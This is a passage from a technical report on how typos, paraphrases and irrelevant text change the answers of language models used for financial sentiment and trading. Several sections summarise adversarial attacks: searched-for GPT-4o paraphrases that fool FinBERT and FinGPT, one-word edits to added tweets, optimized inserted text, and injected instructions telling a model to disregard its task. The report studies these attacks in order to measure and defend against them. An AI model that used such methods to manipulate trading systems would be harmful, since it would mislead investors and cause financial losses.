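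Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, 2026). They altered a random 10% of the words in each question by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text without breaking up any words. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on two of the four sets of questions.

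| Questions | Original | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on questions about a passage, which resemble news analysis more closely than mathematics does. Larger models had the problem too. Keyboard errors reduced the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 over all four sets from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning turned on, the drop was larger, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

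Some of these typos were not neutral because they changed numbers. A keyboard error that turns Norvale's 9% sales growth into 8% is a material edit. Among mathematics problems that the models had answered correctly, swapped letters led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases where they changed a numeral and 33% where they did not. The 33% figure is the better guide to neutral edits, but the test misspelled one word in ten, a much higher rate than in an edited news article.

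The evidence that fragmentation causes the errors is mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared 500 mathematics problems containing keyboard errors with the same problems padded to the same length with neutral words. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64.2% correctly with the errors and 66.2% with the padding, a difference of ten problems. With swapped letters it answered 68.2% correctly, better than with the padding. In a larger set of 4,160 cases, wrong answers were more common where typos had broken words into more fragments, even after allowing for length. But simulated scanning errors, which replace characters with similar-looking ones, fragmented the text more than any other change and hardly affected the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that those fragments were already familiar to the model. A typo therefore seems to do most harm when it produces unfamiliar fragments,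 so a tester can't predict the damage from the number of fragments alone.

### Attention to the wrong words

Tokens influence each other through self-attention. At each position, the model computes a match score for every token, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

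Suppose a position gives "raises" a match score of 2 and gives each of ten irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The weight on "raises" is e²/(e² + 10), or 0.42. If an edit adds an eleventh irrelevant token with a score of 0, the weight falls slightly, to 0.40. If the added token has a score of 3, it takes more than half of the total weight, and the weight on "raises" drops to 0.20. If edit B instead deletes the photo credit, which makes up three of the ten irrelevant tokens, the weight on "raises" increases from 0.42 to 0.51.

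Kim and colleagues proved that standard self-attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case, each token is a single number. Let token i have the value 0, and let a be a fixed weight in the match score. All match scores at that position are then 0, so the N tokens receive equal weights and the output is their mean. The slope of the output as token i changes is

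$$a \times \text{variance of the tokens} + \frac{1}{N}$$

The variance has no upper limit, so the slope has none either. With a = 1 and tokens of 0, 1 and -1, raising the first token by 0.01 raises the output at its position by about 0.01. With tokens of 0, 10 and -10, the same shift raises the output by about 0.67, because it moves weight from -10 to 10 and those values are far apart.

A working language model's sensitivity is still finite despite this theorem, because a fixed vocabulary, a maximum text length and layer normalisation limit the size of the inputs, and self-attention with bounded inputs has a Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues add that this constant could be too large to be informative. When they gave a trained attention layer inputs like those in the proof, with one token at zero and the others random, the outputs spread over a much wider range than the inputs. *Lipschitz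 Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the subject, reports that known bounds for self-attention grow with both the length of the text and the size of the inputs. But these bounds allow every token to change at once, so they are of little use for estimating the effect of a one-word edit to a long article.

Zhu and colleagues found that the fragments of misspelled words often received a larger share of the attention than of the text, particularly in the middle and final layers. With 30% of words misspelled by swapped letters, the fragments received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Fillers received less than 2.5%.

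To test whether this diversion causes the wrong answers, the researchers ran the models on misspelled mathematics problems while restoring parts of the calculation from the correctly spelled versions. Restoring the attention pattern alone reduced accuracy in all four models, and the drop was significant in three. Restoring the embeddings alone significantly improved accuracy in only one. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models, while the result for the fourth was too imprecise to interpret. Attention aimed at the right position doesn't help if the model can't recognise the word there. The percentages are rough because the experiment used a single task and 100 problems per condition, but the results show that diverted attention is only part of the damage.

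Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems to which other researchers had added an irrelevant sentence, and misspelled either words in that sentence or words that mattered to the answer. Misspelling the relevant words lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the irrelevant ones. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller effect ran from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 6.2, so misspelling irrelevant words may have had no effect on accuracy. Both kinds of misspelling diverted attention. By analogy, a typo in Norvale's photo credit should usually do much less harm than one in "raises", although the experiment did not test financial text or the deletion of a whole line.

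The position of the irrelevant words may matter too. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of the language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Every token had some influence, but five to ten dominated, and the first and last were consistently the most influential. The photo credit is the last line of the Norvale article, so edit B removes words from a position where these models were especially sensitive. But the paper measured slopes rather than the effect of real edits. Also, if a program adds an instruction after the article, the credit is no longer at the end of the input.

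### Features that work on average

A model can also respond strongly to an irrelevant word because the word was correlated with the label in its training data, as in the earlier case of the news agency that wrote "stated" and mostly covered companies in decline. Suppose half of the training articles with "said" are positive, but only 40% of those with "stated" are. A simple model that adds up evidence word by word would learn to lower the log-odds of a positive label by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whenever "stated" appears. If the Norvale article starts with log-odds of 0.2, edit A lowers them to about -0.2 and flips the label.

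Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples often exploit such patterns, which they named non-robust features. These are properties of the input that help predict the label on average but stop helping once someone perturbs the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier compared a classifier to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it. Their classifiers worked well on natural images but failed on unusual ones, which suggested that they had not learned the concepts that determine the label. Non-robust features would explain this without any extreme slope or unlucky layer. They might also explain why one adversarial example often fools several models, since models trained on similar data can learn the same misleading pattern.

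The explanations are compatible. In the example, the correlation in the data makes the weight on "stated" negative, and the small effects of several such words add up. But the explanations can be tested differently. If a model has learned to treat "stated" as bad news, the edit should lower the scores of most articles. If the cause is a chance interaction between attention and layers, the edit should raise some scores and lower others.

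### Thresholds

A small change in a score changes the label if it moves the score across a cutoff. Suppose a classifier gives the Norvale item probabilities of 0.40 for positive, 0.38 for neutral and 0.22 for negative. If an edit moves 0.015 from positive to neutral, the probabilities become 0.385 and 0.395, and the label changes to neutral. The same shift would not change the label of an article with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The step from score to label has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two scores can be arbitrarily close and still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. The trading threshold is a second cutoff of this kind.

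So even a model with low sensitivity will flip some labels, mostly in articles where the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave open language models equal amounts of matching good and bad evidence about each of 427 shares and asked them to buy or sell. They then computed the gradient of the model's score for "buy" minus its score for "sell" with respect to individual numbers inside the network. They used this to shortlist influential numbers and chose the one that best controlled the balance between buying and selling.

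Adding a constant to that one number at every token changed 29.6% of decisions in Qwen3-8B, 32.5% in Llama-4-Scout and 21.1% in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Park and colleagues set the constant so that each model would buy and sell equally often. The experiment shows that a change in one internal number can decide many trades when the evidence is balanced. But the researchers searched for this change and made it inside the network, so the experiment doesn't show that a neutral text edit could produce the same shift.

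### The case that transformers favour low sensitivity

Almost all modern language models are transformers, which are networks built around self-attention. Several researchers have found that transformers tend to learn functions whose output changes little when one part of the input changes. These results mostly concern averages over random changes, so they don't necessarily contradict the rest of this section.

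Researchers usually study the effect of small input changes with strings of ones and zeros. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of digits that would each change the output if flipped on their own, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. Parity, the function that determines whether the number of ones is even, has the highest possible average sensitivity because flipping any digit changes the output. Transformers have great difficulty learning parity for long strings, even though some settings of their parameters compute it.

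*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why transformers have difficulty learning functions such as parity, whose output changes when any one digit of the input changes. To compute such a function on a long string, a transformer needs either very large weights or layer normalisation that magnifies tiny differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long inputs, a slight random change to the parameters usually turns the function into a much less sensitive one. The parameter settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points, which training is unlikely to find.

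In one experiment, transformers trained on a random function's outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits, then predicted the outputs for the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive on average than the true ones, and the difference was largest with 128 training strings.

Other studies found the same tendency in more practical settings. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva et al., 2025) reports that transformers are less sensitive to random changes in their tokens than several other types of network, on both images and language. It also found that lower sensitivity is associated with better robustness. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that sensitivity rises during training, including on sentiment classification.

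A scorer can be seriously brittle on some inputs even if its average sensitivity to small changes is low. Imagine a scorer that marks each of the 57 words in the Norvale item as one or zero, then applies one of three rules to the marks. The table shows the effect of changing a single mark, assuming all patterns of marks are equally likely.

| Rule | Average sensitivity | Chance that a random change flips the answer | Share of patterns that a searched-for change can flip |
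|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones even? | 57 | 100% | 100% |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | About 6 | About 11% | About 21% |
| Is the first mark a one? | 1 | About 2% | 100% |

The last rule has by far the lowest average sensitivity, so random changes seldom affect it. But anyone who knows the rule can flip every answer by changing one mark. A model that depended only on whether an article used "said" or "stated" would have the same low average sensitivity, and edit A would flip its prediction every time.

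Under the majority rule, a single change can flip the output only when a pattern has 29 marks on one side and 28 on the other. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) examined how sensitivity varies across inputs, not only its average. They proved that a transformer with random starting parameters almost certainly computes a function that is insensitive at many inputs, and in their experiments this remained true after training. They also found that transformers reliably learn the majority rule. So despite its bias toward low sensitivity, a transformer can be very sensitive where the evidence is close to balanced, which is also where a trading system is closest to changing its decision.

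Hahn and Rofin's proof describes what happens as inputs become very long, and it covers only transformers in which every token can attend to every other, as in BERT. Chatbots use transformers in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether their result holds for these models. They also caution that low sensitivity does not always help with real data.

A bias toward less sensitive rules can even prevent a model from learning the right answer. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers that receive inputs with random errors but must learn the correct labels for the error-free versions. For many functions that depend on only a few digits, the rule that predicts best from the noisy inputs is less sensitive than the true rule. The transformers generally learned a rule closer to the less sensitive one and failed to recover the true one. If the same happened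 with news, a model trained on badly scanned articles might give too little weight to single words that reverse the meaning. It could then pass a test with neutral edit A but miss the change from "raises" to "cuts" in material edit M.

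## How often do models change their answer when the meaning has not changed?

In published tests, edits meant to preserve the meaning changed the model's answer in anywhere from under 5% to over 90% of cases. Much of this spread comes from how the testers chose their edits, and some may come from edits that did change the meaning. Tests on financial text mostly use older, smaller models and edits found by searching for ones that change the answer. Tests of recent general-purpose models mostly use random irrelevant text, and they ask about general knowledge or mathematics rather than company news.

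### Paraphrases of financial sentences

In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used the general-purpose model GPT-4o to reword financial sentences to mislead two specialised sentiment models, FinBERT and FinGPT. FinGPT is a language model trained on a wider range of tasks than FinBERT. The *Journal of Banking and Finance* published the paper in 2026. The figures below come from tommijohnsen's detailed review of it, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

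The researchers used GPT-4o to write 25 paraphrases of each sentence. They ranked each paraphrase by its similarity to the original in GPT-4o's embeddings, divided by its similarity in the target model's embeddings. A paraphrase therefore ranked high if it was close to the original in GPT-4o's embeddings but far from it in the target's. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the top paraphrases, at most three per sentence, kept the original sentiment.

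| Model | Accuracy on original sentences | Accuracy on paraphrases | Flip rate, Financial PhraseBank | Flip rate, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | Flip rate, SEntFiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 71.0% | 30% | 54% | 50% |
| FinGPT | 99.2% | 78.5% | 22% | low forties | low forties |

The accuracy figures are for the Financial PhraseBank, a standard set of about 5,000 sentences from financial news. We can check them against the flip rates. If an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, a model's label can flip only if the model is wrong on at least one of the two versions, because two correct labels are the same label. It follows that

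$$\text{fall in accuracy} \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \text{error rate before} + \text{error rate after}$$

FinBERT's error rate rose from 2.8% to 29.0%, so its flip rate is between 26.2% and 31.8%. FinGPT's error rate rose from 0.8% to 21.5%, so its flip rate is between 20.7% and 22.3%. The reported flip rates of 30% and 22% fall inside these ranges, so the review's figures are at least consistent with each other. The ranges are narrow because both models started with almost every answer right. A model with 80% accuracy on both versions could have a flip rate anywhere from 0% to 40%.

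FinBERT's developers trained it on the Financial PhraseBank, so its 97.2% on that set partly reflects its training on those sentences. Flips were more common on the other two sets, which were not in its training data. Those two sets are closer to what a trading system handles, because it receives new text every day.

None of these rates estimates how often ordinary rewording changes a model's answer, because the researchers picked paraphrases that were likely to change it. The PhraseBank result does put a lower limit on the rate for random paraphrases. If 30% of sentences had at least one paraphrase, out of 25, that flipped FinBERT's answer, then a paraphrase drawn at random from the 25 would flip it at least 1.2% of the time (0.30/25). The random rate could be much higher, though it is presumably below 30%, since the ranking should do better than chance.

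Leippold and Turetken's abstract describes the attack as white-box, meaning that the attacker can look inside the target model, while the review describes it as black-box, apparently because it uses no gradients. "White-box" seems more accurate because the attack ranks paraphrases using the target model's own embeddings. Anyone can download FinBERT and compute its embeddings, but an outsider could not do this with a firm's private model.

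### What the successful paraphrases had in common

Both models rely on words that give the direction of a change. They detect good news when profit "rose to" a figure, but may miss it when profit "reached" that figure or when the sentence gives the earlier figure first. The two numbers still show that profit went up, so the models appear to react to the verb without comparing the numbers.

FinBERT classifies a sentence as positive when it says a company "narrowed" its net loss, but can switch to negative when it says the loss "fell" or "dropped". "Fell" is bad news in most financial sentences, so FinBERT appears to be relying on one of the patterns discussed earlier, which help on average but fail in particular cases.

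A single word can also outweigh the rest of the sentence. A forecast that sales will be between 950 million and 1 billion euros is neutral, but FinBERT labelled it negative when a paraphrase said that sales were expected "to fall between" the same two figures.

These weaknesses do not explain every flip. In one of the review's examples, operating profit "rose 10 percent" to 566 million euros from 515 million. A model that labels this sentence positive can label its paraphrase neutral. The paraphrase leaves out the percentage, which a reader can work out from the two amounts, but it contains both "increased" and "up", so a missing direction word can't be the cause.

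The two models' predictions also change in different ways. FinGPT's mostly went from positive to neutral. This happened to 35% of its positive predictions on the Twitter set and 36% on SEntFiN, while fewer than 11% became negative. FinBERT's went from positive to negative more often, with over 20% doing so on the PhraseBank. A change from positive to negative can turn a buy into a sell, whereas a change to neutral usually only removes the signal, so the difference between the models matters more to a trader than it would appear from their overall flip rates.

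Random variation between runs cannot explain FinBERT's changed answers, because a classifier of this kind computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. FinGPT generates its answers, so random variation might contribute a little, depending on its settings. Both models are much weaker than current general-purpose ones. According to tommijohnsen, classifiers like FinBERT are still used because they are cheap to run.

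### One word in an added tweet

Random and searched-for edits are easiest to compare when the same researchers try both on the same models. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests both on three small neural networks, Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, which use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 shares from 2014 to 2016. The researchers left the original tweets in place and added a near-copy of one of them, with a single word replaced or deleted, as if another user had quoted it. In the random version, the researchers chose what to alter at random. In the searched-for versions, they used one of two optimisation methods to choose the tweet, word and replacement that most damaged the model's prediction.

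| Model | Random replacement | Searched-for replacement | Random deletion | Searched-for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 11.8% to 16.8% | 3.6% | 11.0% to 12.1% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 14.1% to 16.4% | 4.0% | 10.2% to 10.6% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% to 19.7% | 11.9% | 11.6% to 12.1% |

Each figure is the share of originally correct predictions that became wrong, and the ranges cover the two search methods. With replacements, the more effective search flipped nearly four times as many of Stocknet's predictions as random choice did, but fewer than twice as many of FinLSTM's. With deletions, searching flipped hardly any more of FinLSTM's predictions than random choice did.

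That last result suggests that the altered word did not always cause the flip. Every test added a tweet, and Xie and colleagues report no comparison in which the added tweet was an exact copy. FinLSTM's prediction flipped 11.9% of the time whether a random word was replaced or deleted, and about as often when the deletion was optimised. If adding an exact copy would have flipped 10% of predictions, most of the "random edit" rate would come from repeating the tweet. A real repeat might also be informative, since it shows that someone found the first tweet worth repeating.

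The table leaves out flips from wrong to right because the researchers tested only predictions that were initially correct. They put the best accuracy in this kind of forecasting at about 60%, so the test would exclude a large share of a typical model's predictions.

The attack on Stocknet succeeded considerably more often when the altered tweet replaced the original than when it was added alongside it. When the altered tweet is added, the original still influences the prediction. Neutral edit A ("said" to "stated") also replaces the original text, so success rates for added tweets may understate how often a similar search could change a prediction by editing a news article.

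The replacements were probably not all neutral. The method picked synonyms by the similarity of their embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, even when they mean different things. In the paper's example, the method changed a mining company's announcement that it expected details "to be filled in on Tuesday" to say that it expected them "to be exercised". "Exercised" is not a synonym for "filled in", and the new sentence makes little sense.

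Xie and colleagues also simulated trading. The strategy started with 10,000 dollars, bought the shares that Stocknet predicted would rise the next day, and sold them a day later. After about two years it had about 7,500 dollars left without the attack and 4,300 with it. The strategy lost a quarter of its money even on unaltered tweets, so the simulation shows that edits found by search can make a bad strategy worse, but not how much they would cost a profitable one. The researchers did not simulate random edits. If they altered only the inputs of predictions that would have been right, as they did for the flip rates, the simulation also overstates the loss from the attack, because a real attacker can't know in advance which predictions those are.

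The highest rate in the financial literature, 93.4%, comes from a different kind of test, which adds text to the input instead of rewording it. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports this success rate for its best single combination, FinBERT on positive tweets. The rate counts inputs whose output the researchers classed as a "successful compromise". The attack first optimises the added text using access to the model's internals, then turns it into fluent English.

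The study also shows how much the search contributes. On the Financial PhraseBank, the full method succeeded against FinBERT 92.5% of the time, while a version that searched for the added text at random succeeded 12.3% of the time. An older attack that swaps individual words for synonyms, the closest of the tested methods to edit A, succeeded against FinBERT 6% to 9% of the time across the three datasets. When Liu and colleagues attack whole trading agents, they instead use "success rate" to mean the fall in accuracy. The accuracy of one agent built on the model Qwen3-8B fell from 89% to 36%, which they report as a success rate of 53%. By the inequality above, that agent's flip rate could be anywhere from 53% to 75%.

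### Irrelevant text and recent general-purpose models

Large general-purpose models often keep the same average accuracy when a tester adds irrelevant text, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that many individual answers change. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on up to 500 questions from each of four standard tests: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

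The irrelevant text consisted of pseudo-words, strings of three to eight random letters that are not English words. The researchers made ten such passages of about 10,000 tokens each and placed them before the question. Each model answered every question 20 times without a passage and twice with each of the ten, so there were 20 answers in both conditions. Let $\Delta_i$ be the share of correct answers to question i with the passages, minus the share without them. The average of $\Delta_i$ over all questions is the change in accuracy, and the researchers call the average size of the change the model's instability:

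$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 18 of 20 attempts without the passages and 8 of 20 with them, while its score on a second question rises from 5 of 20 to 15 of 20. Average accuracy does not change, but the instability is 50 percentage points.

Some of the measured instability is run-to-run noise, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from the answers without passages and subtracted. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, noise accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points measured, leaving 2.4 points.

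The table shows the corrected results on MMLU-Pro. The columns for gains and losses are calculated from the change in accuracy and the instability, assuming that noise adds equally to both columns. All figures except the baseline accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without passages | Change in accuracy | Instability | Gains | Losses | Average loss on the worst-hit 10% of questions |
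|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | -2.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | -3.6 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | -0.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
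| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of an effect that average accuracy doesn't show. Its average accuracy was the same with and without the passages, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions and rose enough on others to make up for it. In a few other cases, the problem was visible in the average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and adding pages of nonsense raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points.

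Instability measures how much the chance of a right answer changes on each question, not how many answers change. A question that goes from always right to always wrong adds as much to it as ten questions that each become 10 percentage points less likely to be answered correctly. Instability probably understates the number of changed answers, because it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. It also averages over the ten passages, so if one passage helps on a question and another hurts, their effects cancel out.

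The changes were concentrated in a small part of each test. Together, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that deteriorated most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. The questions that deteriorated most were mostly different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between models in how much each question changed was 0.00, and the overlap between their worst-hit questions was 0.09, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. Measurement noise was too small to explain such a low correlation.

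This is relevant to the argument by Hofweber and colleagues that many trading models might make the same mistake at once. The models' mistakes on random irrelevant text seem to be largely independent, so an odd passage in a news feed should not send every fund in the same direction. An edit found by searching for one that changes a model's prediction might still work on several models, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

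A tester also could not have identified the vulnerable questions by reading them. The model's answers were no more likely to change on questions that other models judged ambiguous than on clear ones. The model's own uncertainty was a better guide. Passages tended to have a larger effect on questions where its answers already varied without a passage (a rank correlation of 0.21, using separate data for the two measurements), but this variation did not predict whether the effect would be good or bad. The larger effect on uncertain questions agrees with the earlier point that flips should be most common where the evidence is evenly balanced.

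The study also tested shorter passages of nonsense, which are closer to the edits made in ordinary news processing, such as deleting a photo credit, than 10,000-token passages are. Passages of ten tokens, roughly the scale of neutral edit B, caused some instability in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. As the passages got longer, losses on the worst-hit questions kept growing for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5. Length also changed which questions were affected. In GPT-5.4, the effects of 10-token and 10,000-token passages had a correlation of 0.08, so a test with short additions would poorly predict the effect of long ones.

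The researchers also replaced the pseudo-words with random tokens, with web pages, and with a conversation in which the model had answered other questions from the same test. All three made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, and the conversation had the largest effect. A trading agent that analyzes one company after another in a single session is in a similar position, because its earlier analyses are still in its context when it reads the next article.

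Models were more stable when they reasoned before answering. When GPT-4.1 worked through each MMLU-Pro question step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst-hit questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning likewise brought GPT-5.4 most of the way to GPT-5.5's results, but raising the level from medium to high did not further reduce the worst losses. In the typo experiments described earlier, however, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with extended reasoning than without it. One possible reason is that a model can use reasoning to set irrelevant text aside, but it has to work with a misspelled word because the word is part of the question.

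A more accurate model can be less stable. Among the smaller open models tested, versions trained to follow instructions were less stable than the versions before that training. The training raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 12B on MMLU, an older test of the same kind, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised the model's average loss on the worst-hit questions from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Trading systems that use a general-purpose model normally use an instruction-trained one.

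Of these studies, this one uses the most clearly neutral edits, because random letters contain no facts and nobody has to judge whether they change the right answer. The models were recent, although Robinhood's trading agents already offer newer ones. The main doubt is whether the results apply to finance, because judging an article's tone is a different task from answering an exam question. Many of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, which matter less when the task is to recognise that a raised profit forecast is good news.

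### Other tests on general-purpose models

Freda Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that one irrelevant sentence could make language models fail school mathematics problems they would otherwise solve. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues studied how this happens inside five open models. Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts the odds of that answer to about a third if the scores of all other words stay the same. A longer sentence about computers lowers the score by 2.3, which cuts the odds to a tenth. The single word "Calculator" lowers it by only 0.2, and a sentence about the capital of France raises it by 1.8.

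A lower score need not change the answer, since "Berlin" may still be far ahead of every other word. But irrelevant text did reduce accuracy on four question-answering and mathematics tasks. Kukreja and colleagues recovered 57% of the loss on average by preventing about ten of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that perform self-attention, from attending to that text. This is good evidence that the text caused the errors. However, the 57% is a share of lost accuracy and doesn't measure how often answers changed. The models also date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters.

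For the factual questions, the researchers removed irrelevant paragraphs that mentioned the subject, the answer or anything closely related. They read the scores directly from the model instead of sampling answers, so that part of the work had no run-to-run noise.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports more reassuring evidence on stronger models. The study used a language model to generate 4,473 altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems, graded by how much of the text had changed. The table shows the results for the kinds of edit closest to this report's subject. Each score is the share of correct answers, weighted so that heavily altered problems count for more.

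| Type of edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing errors and similar noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Layout and formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Padding with inessential detail | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

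None of these edits affected the two stronger models much. GPT-4o mini did badly with irrelevant sentences and padding. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, did badly with typing errors but slightly better than usual with padding. Paraphrasing lowered every model's score by 1.5 to 3.8 points. Earlier researchers had reported much larger effects on the same problems, including drops of up to 65% from one added clause that seemed relevant. Newer models have therefore probably improved.

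These averages may not show some flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 6% of the original problems and 8% of the paraphrases wrong, so its flip rate could be between about 2% and 14%. For o4-mini, the upper limit is about 5%. These limits are approximate because of the weighting. Golsefid ran each altered problem once and did not subtract run-to-run noise. Most of the models used settings that keep this noise low, but o4-mini does not allow those settings.

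Golsefid also added instructions that contradicted the task, such as a sentence telling the model to disregard the problem. Among the edits that left the right answer unchanged, only these pushed all four models below 80% of their normal accuracy, though o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell that far only at the most forceful level. An article containing such a sentence would be a risk for a trading agent. But adding an instruction is not a neutral edit in the ordinary sense, because it is meant to change how the model uses the facts about the company, even if it alters none of them.

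In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found an even smaller effect. They gave 13 models a worked solution to a school mathematics problem, with superfluous remarks inserted between the steps, and asked for the final answer. The remarks lowered average accuracy from 97.8% to 97.4%. Only the smallest model, Ministral 3B, lost as much as 6 points, and nine of the 13 lost nothing. If an answer changed, it must have been wrong either with or without the remarks, so the average flip rate was at most the sum of the two error rates, 2.2% + 2.6%, or 4.8%.

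However, this test was much easier than the others. The inserted remarks left the correct solution intact, and in the paper's example, that solution already ends with the answer. The problem asks for the age of a woman called Rachel, which is 19, and one remark repeats the number by saying that her favourite number is 19. The result shows that models can copy an answer out of a cluttered text, which is easier than working one out from a cluttered question.

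The results from general-purpose models therefore differ partly because the tasks differ. Extra words did little harm where the text contained the answer or the problem was easy for the model, and more harm where the model had been unsure. Most news, such as a headline about a raised profit forecast, is probably easy in this sense. Articles with mixed news are more of a concern, such as one about a company that raises its forecast and loses its finance director on the same day.

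### Did the edits keep the meaning?

If an edit changes the meaning, a changed answer may be correct, and counting it as a flip makes the model look worse than it is. For all the edits in this section except pseudo-words and pure layout changes, a person or a program had to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. Most of the studies used another language model or a similarity score for this.

A high similarity score is weak evidence that an edit kept the meaning the same. Liu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.85 between the embeddings of original and altered texts, where 1 would be identical. But material edit M changes only one word in a ten-word headline, from "raises" to "cuts", so the two versions would probably also score as very similar.

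Some researchers use a language model to check whether one text entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Golsefid required the altered problem to entail the original. This catches an edit that removes or contradicts a fact but can miss one that adds a fact. "Norvale raises its forecast and its chief executive resigns" entails "Norvale raises its forecast", but investors would not treat the two as equivalent. Partly for this reason, Golsefid added a second check, in which a language model judged whether inserted material was irrelevant. The full set of checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates, or 21%. Some of these may have failed for reasons unrelated to meaning, but the rate is high enough that testers should probably check a language model's rewordings before using them.

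Searching for paraphrases that the target model treats as different makes the problem worse. Suppose 2% of GPT-4o's paraphrases alter the meaning slightly and its own check misses them. In a random sample, they would add at most 2 percentage points to the flip rate. But with 25 paraphrases per sentence, about 40% of sentences would have at least one faulty candidate (1 - 0.98²⁵), if the faults are independent. The search will tend to pick these because their meaning has changed. The ranking that Leippold and Turetken used partly guards against this by favouring candidates that GPT-4o rates as close to the original, but it doesn't help when GPT-4o misses a change that FinBERT correctly detects.

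GPT-4o's final check also covered sentiment, which is narrower than meaning. That is enough for testing a sentiment label, because the right label stays the same if the sentiment does, but it would not be enough for testing a model that forecasts returns. A paraphrase that turned "rose 9%" into "rose strongly" would keep the sentiment but lose a number that investors use.

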